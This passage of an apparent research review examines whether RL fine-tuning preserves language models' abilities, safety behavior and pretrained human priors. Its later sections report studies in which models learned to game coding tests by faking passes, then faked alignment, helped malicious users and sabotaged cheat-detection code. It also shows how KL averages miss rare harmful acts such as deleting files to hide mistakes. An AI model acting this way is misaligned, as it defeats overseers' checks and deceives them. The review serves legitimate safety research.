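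Wang and colleagues had the starting model write 64 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition, then measured how likely each later version of the model was to write the same tokens. These log-probabilities also changed almost linearly. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. The average change over these solutions would have given an estimate of forward KL, but they report how linear the changes were, not how far the policy had moved. They also didn't test abilities outside mathematics and coding.

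Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found an even more regular pattern over 500 GRPO steps in three Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they identified the single direction that best described its path through training. Movement along this direction was close to linear, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. In one typical matrix, this direction accounted for 81.4% of the movement in the five main directions.

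Random steps would produce almost the same pattern. In a space with this many dimensions, the main direction of a random path accounts for about 84% of the movement in the top five directions, and a straight line fits the movement along that direction with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. The method picks out whichever direction the path took, so it finds a smooth trend even when there is no drift.

Wei and colleagues provide better evidence. They used the first 75 steps of a 1.5B model's training to predict its weights at step 500. The predicted model scored 71.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 71.5% for the model actually trained for 500 steps. The prediction could not have worked this well if the early weight changes had been random, so training must have moved the weights in a fairly stable, useful direction.

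Going further in that direction sometimes made the model much worse. When Wei and colleagues extrapolated from the first 50 steps of an 8B model, its score was 86.2% at step 400, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, compared with 73.9% before any RL. When they extrapolated from the first 125 steps, it still scored 85.6% at step 1,000, so errors in the estimated direction probably caused much of the collapse. In a real run, training would also correct for falling scores, but it would have no signal to correct for losses in abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

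The linear pattern holds for 500 to 1,200 steps, mostly on mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that it breaks down when a model's outputs lose variety. They also expect the path to bend when the training problems change, as they did during ProRL. Zhu and colleagues examined only the weights of RL agents and did not test what the agents had forgotten.

### Forgetting during RL

RL can damage one ability while improving most others. Phan and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning problems, without a KL penalty. Its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that a description refers to, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. But seven of the other eight benchmarks improved, and the average over all nine rose by 6.5 points. This is clearer evidence of RL's effect than their comparison of publicly released reasoning models, because some of those models had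 also been trained on written-out reasoning.

Phan and colleagues then mixed general data into the training, including tasks that involved locating objects and reading text in images. With equal weight on every objective, this brought the LISA score back to 65.2. Adding a KL penalty made no difference to the LISA score and lowered the score on a difficult reasoning benchmark from 31.9 to 29.6. The penalty applies only to prompts in the training mix, so it can't directly protect behavior on other prompts.

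The full method, RECAP, also gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or fluctuating, and it reached 67.2 on LISA. These adjustments are small at the default settings, where an objective that fluctuates as much as the reasoning score did late in training gets about 6% more weight than one that has settled. Most of the recovery had already come from the general data, which included tasks closely related to LISA.

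Forgetting across successive RL tasks seems to depend on how closely the tasks are related. In *RL Forgets!*, models lost about 10 points on average after learning five quite different tasks in a row. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five sequences of related tasks, such as ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, and scores on earlier tasks fell by only 2.5 points on average. However, each sequence had just 500 steps, which left 50 for each of the ten kinds of puzzle.

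To find out why so little was lost, they measured whether an update for one puzzle would also help with another, and found that it would for 82% of pairs. One model got better at puzzles about pouring water between jugs both before and after it trained on them. Some of the retention therefore came from continued practice of shared skills, which would not protect an ability that has little in common with the new tasks.

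The models still ended at only 88% of the score they reached by learning all the tasks together. To explain the gap, the researchers split the final average over $T$ tasks into four parts:

$$
\text{final} = \text{start} + \text{direct gain} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\big(\text{head start} + \text{later change}\big)
$$

The direct gain comes from training on a task itself, the head start from training on earlier tasks, and the later change from training on subsequent ones. Forgetting is a negative later change. They then tested several remedies. The middle columns give each part's contribution to the final score, in percentage points relative to plain sequential RL:

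| Method | Head start | Direct gain | Later change | Final score compared with joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| KL penalty toward the model before each task | +0.6 | −5.0 | +5.4 | 95 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.7 | 87 |
| Replay of earlier prompts | +2.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 | 103 |

The KL penalty more than eliminated the average forgetting, but it reduced learning by about as much. Replay worked best overall even though it slightly increased forgetting, because the models learned each new task better. On the algorithmic puzzles, replay raised the final score from 49.9% to 63.3% when the current model wrote new answers to the old prompts, but lowered it to 47.5% when the researchers reused old answers.

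A model can even start failing problems it had learned to solve on the task it is training on. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8B model with GRPO on difficult questions about images. Over 450 steps, the model solved about 500 of the validation problems at least once, but by the end it was getting about 190 of those wrong. Accuracy leveled off after roughly 100 steps, while the number of previously solved problems that the model got wrong kept growing.

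These losses occur because a prompt stops contributing to GRPO's updates once every sampled answer to it is correct. Updates from other prompts can then change the model's answers to that prompt, and nothing counters this until the prompt comes up again and some of the sampled answers are wrong.

Some of the apparent losses are due to chance, though. A model that solves a problem half the time will often solve it once and fail later without having forgotten anything. Qin and colleagues also rechecked problems on which every sampled answer had once been correct. In 269 of 1,275 checks, at least one of the eight answers was now wrong, but a model with a constant success rate of 97% would get at least one of eight answers wrong about as often.

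Repeated sampling gives a more reliable estimate. Qin and colleagues took 292 problems that the starting model solved up to half the time and sampled 64 answers to each. After GRPO, the model could no longer solve 11.0% of them at all. The starting model may have solved some of these only once or twice in 64 attempts.

The researchers' remedy, ReMind, keeps a list of mastered prompts and periodically gives some of them back to the model, which writes new answers. Any prompt with a wrong answer returns to the list. Reviews made up only about 2% of training prompts, but they cut the share of completely lost problems to 6.8% and raised the average over eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier prompts raised the average to 62.9%, so more than half of the gain came from seeing old prompts again. When Qin and colleagues trained from the same checkpoint but delayed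 the reviews by 5 to 40 steps, longer delays led to larger losses.

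## Does less forgetting mean that human priors survive?

Less forgetting makes it more plausible that a model's human priors survive, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. It's more plausible because RL mostly strengthens answers the model already gives, and in some tests it left refusals of harmful requests nearly unchanged. However, most of the experiments measured abilities rather than values, and most started from models that developers had already post-trained. RL on a narrow task has also changed how models behave far outside that task.

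### The argument from retention

The argument can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model humanlike ways of reasoning, speaking and valuing.
2. RL on the model's own answers changes the model little.
3. Training that changes a model little leaves these humanlike ways in place.

Researchers have made similar but narrower claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that on-policy training could help developers preserve safety behavior, and they consider a model's own outputs safer to learn from than internet text or other agents' experience. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety. Both claims concern preserving an existing model's behavior, which may differ from what the model learned in pretraining.

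Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the idea that RL reweights existing behavior. They assume that every answer follows one of a fixed set of paths. Path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$, and RL changes only how often the model takes each path. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results. The safety rate on a prompt then changes by

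$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}.
$$

If safe and unsafe paths succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. If unsafe paths succeed more often, RL makes the model less safe.

For cases where safety and success are related, Cho and colleagues prove that safety can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between distributions. This limit is often too loose to help. For the closest policy that is always correct, $\chi^2$ equals $1/p(S) - 1$, where $p(S)$ is the starting success rate. A model that starts at 90% could therefore lose up to 33 percentage points of safety on that prompt, and the formula sets no limit for a model that starts at 50% or below.

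The theory also treats each prompt separately. A mathematics reward does not score replies to harmful requests, so under the theory the best policy for those requests is the starting one. This leaves out spillover from one kind of prompt to another, which is the main concern for human priors.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied tasks such as picking a random number. The pretrained model could produce many different distributions of numbers, depending on the prompt. SFT narrowed these to one distribution that the pretrained model already had. RL then reweighted the numbers in that distribution but mostly kept to the same ones. This supports the view that RL adds little that is new, but most of the pretrained model's variety had already disappeared during SFT.

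### Safety behavior after RL

Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful requests, using a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. These are the shares of harmful replies for Qwen 2.5 32B-Instruct and three models trained from it:

| Type of request | Number of requests | Starting model (%) | After RL (%) | OpenThinker, after SFT (%) | s1.1, after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
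| Mixed harmful requests | 1,000 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech | 178 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Harmful questions | 100 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that RL preserves safety. Across all their comparisons, the share of harmful replies rose by an average of 24.8 percentage points after SFT and fell by an average of 3.2 points after RL.

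The individual results are less reassuring than the average. On the largest test, RL raised the 32B model's share of harmful replies from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The average looks better partly because it includes two RL models trained from Qwen 2.5 Math 7B. Before RL, that model gave harmful replies to 62.6% of requests on the same test, and RL lowered this to 52.6% in one run and 38.0% in the other. In the other four RL models, the share rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

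RL still did much less damage than SFT in these comparisons. But other groups trained the two SFT models with their own data and settings, so the gap may not be due only to the training method.

Other retention studies offer less direct evidence about safety. Chen and colleagues reported the results of their two safety tests only as part of an average, which could hide a drop in refusals.

Joshi and colleagues report separate safety scores for SFT and self-distillation, which trains on the model's own answers but does not use a reward. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, where higher is safer:

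| New task | Resisting jailbreaks, SFT (%) | Resisting jailbreaks, self-distillation (%) | Refusing harmful requests, SFT (%) | Refusing harmful requests, self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.5 | 21.5 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry | 18.0 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Tool use | 17.6 | 15.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam | 10.7 | 11.8 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

Self-distillation lowered both scores on every task, and on chemistry it lowered them more than SFT did. None of the three tasks involved harmful requests. Training a model on its own answers is therefore not enough to preserve safety behavior. If RL does better, it is probably because its reward requires a smaller change.

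### Can models recover lost behavior?

A model that stops showing a behavior may still be capable of it. Suhas Kotha and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning makes a model treat too many prompts as examples of the fine-tuning task. If so, a prompt that looks less like that task should bring the old behavior back. They translated prompts into other languages, because fine-tuning data are mostly in English. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some harmful output that safety training had suppressed.

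*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models on random answers until they stopped performing a task correctly. It then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the right answers. The probe worked about as well as it had before the forgetting, so the information was still in the model even though the model no longer used it.

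In *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, researchers removed the image-processing part of a model that had learned spatial reasoning through SFT and retrained it separately. This part performed worse than the same part of the original model, so SFT seems to have damaged the representations themselves.

Repairing a model doesn't show whether an ability had survived fine-tuning. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a small add-on network that restores general abilities while the fine-tuned weights stay frozen. The add-on might be reactivating abilities the model still has or supplying ones it lost.

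A stronger claim is that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to springs connected end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiffest spring stretches least. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness. A small amount of new training data then changes the model's fit to dataset $i$ by an amount that is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

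$$
\Delta \text{KL}_i \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}
$$

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas real models train on them in sequence, and later data can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

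Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved copies at three points in training. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The second direction gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They take this as evidence that undoing alignment is easier than extending it. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the model had less to learn.

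In the second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster before leveling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies this account to individual examples. It proposes that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would say do the most to return it to its behavior before alignment.

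Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same reversal without assuming a special tendency to return to pretrained behavior. SFT lowers the probability of the model's current outputs and raises the probability of the training examples. If the model nearly always gives one of a few safe replies, contrary examples sharply lower the probability of those replies.

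In their simplest case, a model makes one choice and gives an aligned answer with probability $a$. If $q_i$ and $r_j$ are its distributions over aligned and misaligned answers, the push away from its current behavior is

$$
\text{rebound} = -a\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-a)\sum_j r_j^2.
$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and the model has ten equally likely answers of each kind. The rebound is then −0.08. If the model has only two aligned answers, the rebound is −0.44, so alignment would be much easier to reverse. If the model is instead misaligned 90% of the time, with ten answers of each kind, the rebound is +0.08, so the same effect would make misalignment easier to reverse.

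Huang and colleagues also predict that earlier alignment leaves a trace. In their experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, models that had lost a behavior learned in alignment training relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A simple return to the pretrained state would not explain this. So later training can suppress what a model learned earlier, whether in pretraining or in post-training.

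These experiments used supervised training, so they don't establish whether RL suppresses behavior or erases it. They do make permanent loss seem less likely, but a suppressed tendency offers little protection while the model is acting against it. The tendencies that survive also include bad ones, since human text contains cruelty and deception as well as kindness.

### Which starting model?

Most retention experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so they show only that RL preserved the behavior of an assistant. In the random-number experiment by Samanta and colleagues, most of the loss had occurred by the end of SFT, so a comparison that began there would have missed it.

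Cho and colleagues include an RL model trained directly from a base model, Qwen 2.5 7B. On the largest test, its share of harmful replies was 26.1% before RL and 28.2% after. On the four smaller tests, the share stayed level on controversial topics and rose by 1.2 points on hate speech, 4 on harmful questions and 10 on physical safety. The 10-point rise comes from only 100 requests and could be chance. RL apparently changed this model's overall response to harmful requests very little. But a count of harmful replies doesn't measure whether the model can still write in as many voices as before.

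The answer also depends on whether a model's "human prior" means the range of characters it can produce or the character it produces by default. RL could preserve the whole range and still change the default, and for most users the default matters more.

### Changes that benchmarks and KL can miss

A model's values can change with little loss of ability. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows this in reward models, which score answers during preference training. The researchers fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one narrow area, with the harmful answer marked as better. In one Llama-based model, the preference for harmful answers rose from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3% across seven other areas. Training on harmless pairs did not have this effect. The model's score on a general benchmark barely fell, so a study that measured forgetting with such benchmarks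 would have reported good retention.

The reward models learned from fixed preference pairs rather than through RL on their own answers. The result still matters for RL because a model trained on scores from a reward model with reversed preferences would learn those preferences too.

KL can also miss important changes if they are rare. Suppose 1% of prompts give a model an opportunity for some harmful act, such as deleting a user's files to hide a mistake. Before training, the model takes the opportunity 0.1% of the time, and afterward 10% of the time. Nothing else changes. On the affected prompts, forward KL is

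$$
0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9} + 0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.1} \approx 0.1 \text{ nats}.
$$

If training makes a harmful act 100 times as common, the act might happen about 1,000 times a day instead of 10 in a model that handles a million prompts a day. Averaged over all prompts, this change adds only about 0.001 nats of KL divergence between the original and trained models. By comparison, raising the success rate on a task from 50% to 99% takes at least 1.61 nats on that task's prompts.

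Even if the rate of the new behavior rose from 0.1% to 99% on the affected prompts, the average forward KL would increase by only about 0.046 nats. Reverse KL is more sensitive to new behavior, but in the original example it is still only about 0.004 nats.

Sampling makes such changes even harder to detect. If researchers estimate KL from 100 random prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them gives the model an opportunity for the act. Researchers could find the problem easily by testing the right situation, because the model now misbehaves there one time in ten, but they would have to think of that situation first.

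Studies of forgetting also leave out the trained task, where RL changes behavior most. Say a model must write code that passes a set of tests. At the start, 20% of its answers are honest solutions that pass, 2% pass by cheating and 78% fail. The policy closest to the starting model that always passes keeps honest solutions ten times as common as cheating, so it cheats about 9% of the time.

On a harder problem, honest solutions might pass only 0.1% of the time while cheating still works 2% of the time. The closest policy that always passes then cheats about 95% of the time. RL has done what the retention argument describes by reinforcing the model's own successful answers and finding the nearest policy that always passes. The model could keep all its other abilities and still have learned to cheat on nearly every hard problem.

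### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Learning to cheat at coding is more worrying because narrow training can change a model's behavior well beyond the trained task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* notes that researchers have since produced it in a model with only 0.5 billion weights, and with an adapter that changes a weight matrix in a single direction. A very small change to the weights can therefore change a model's behavior broadly.

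Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that RL can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers in narrow areas. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions too, and the effect was stronger in a version that had no safety training.

To find out why, they compared internal activations in GPT-4o before and after narrow fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, became much more active. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better, which is evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

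The misalignment caused by training on insecure code was also easy to reverse. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to about zero. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses good behavior without erasing it.

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to ordinary RL training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) began with a pretrained model and gave it descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. One way was to make a program exit early and signal that all its tests had passed. They then trained the model with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process that were vulnerable to such cheating.

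The model learned to cheat, and other misconduct appeared at about the same time. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, although the reward did not require any of this. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behavior in chats, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

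Three remedies were effective. Developers could prevent the cheating, use more varied situations in safety training, or tell the model during RL that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

Inoculation prompting is the best clue to what caused the wider misconduct. The cheating was nearly the same with and without the new instruction, so cheating alone can't be the cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model had learned from pretraining that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, and that cheating no longer implied a bad character when the prompt allowed it. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which training that rewards an act also strengthens the kinds of character who would perform it, leads to the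 same explanation.

If this is right, the experiments don't show that RL erased the human prior. A model with no humanlike associations would be unlikely to connect a trick in a programming test with sabotage or malice. The model seems to have kept those associations and moved toward a worse character.

Human text contains both conscientious workers and resentful cheats. Even if RL preserves most of what a model learned from people, the model can still become more like the cheats without forgetting either, which undermines the argument from retention. Whether the model shifts this way depends partly on what the reward encourages and how the training prompts describe the rewarded behavior. Average KL and ability benchmarks don't measure this shift.
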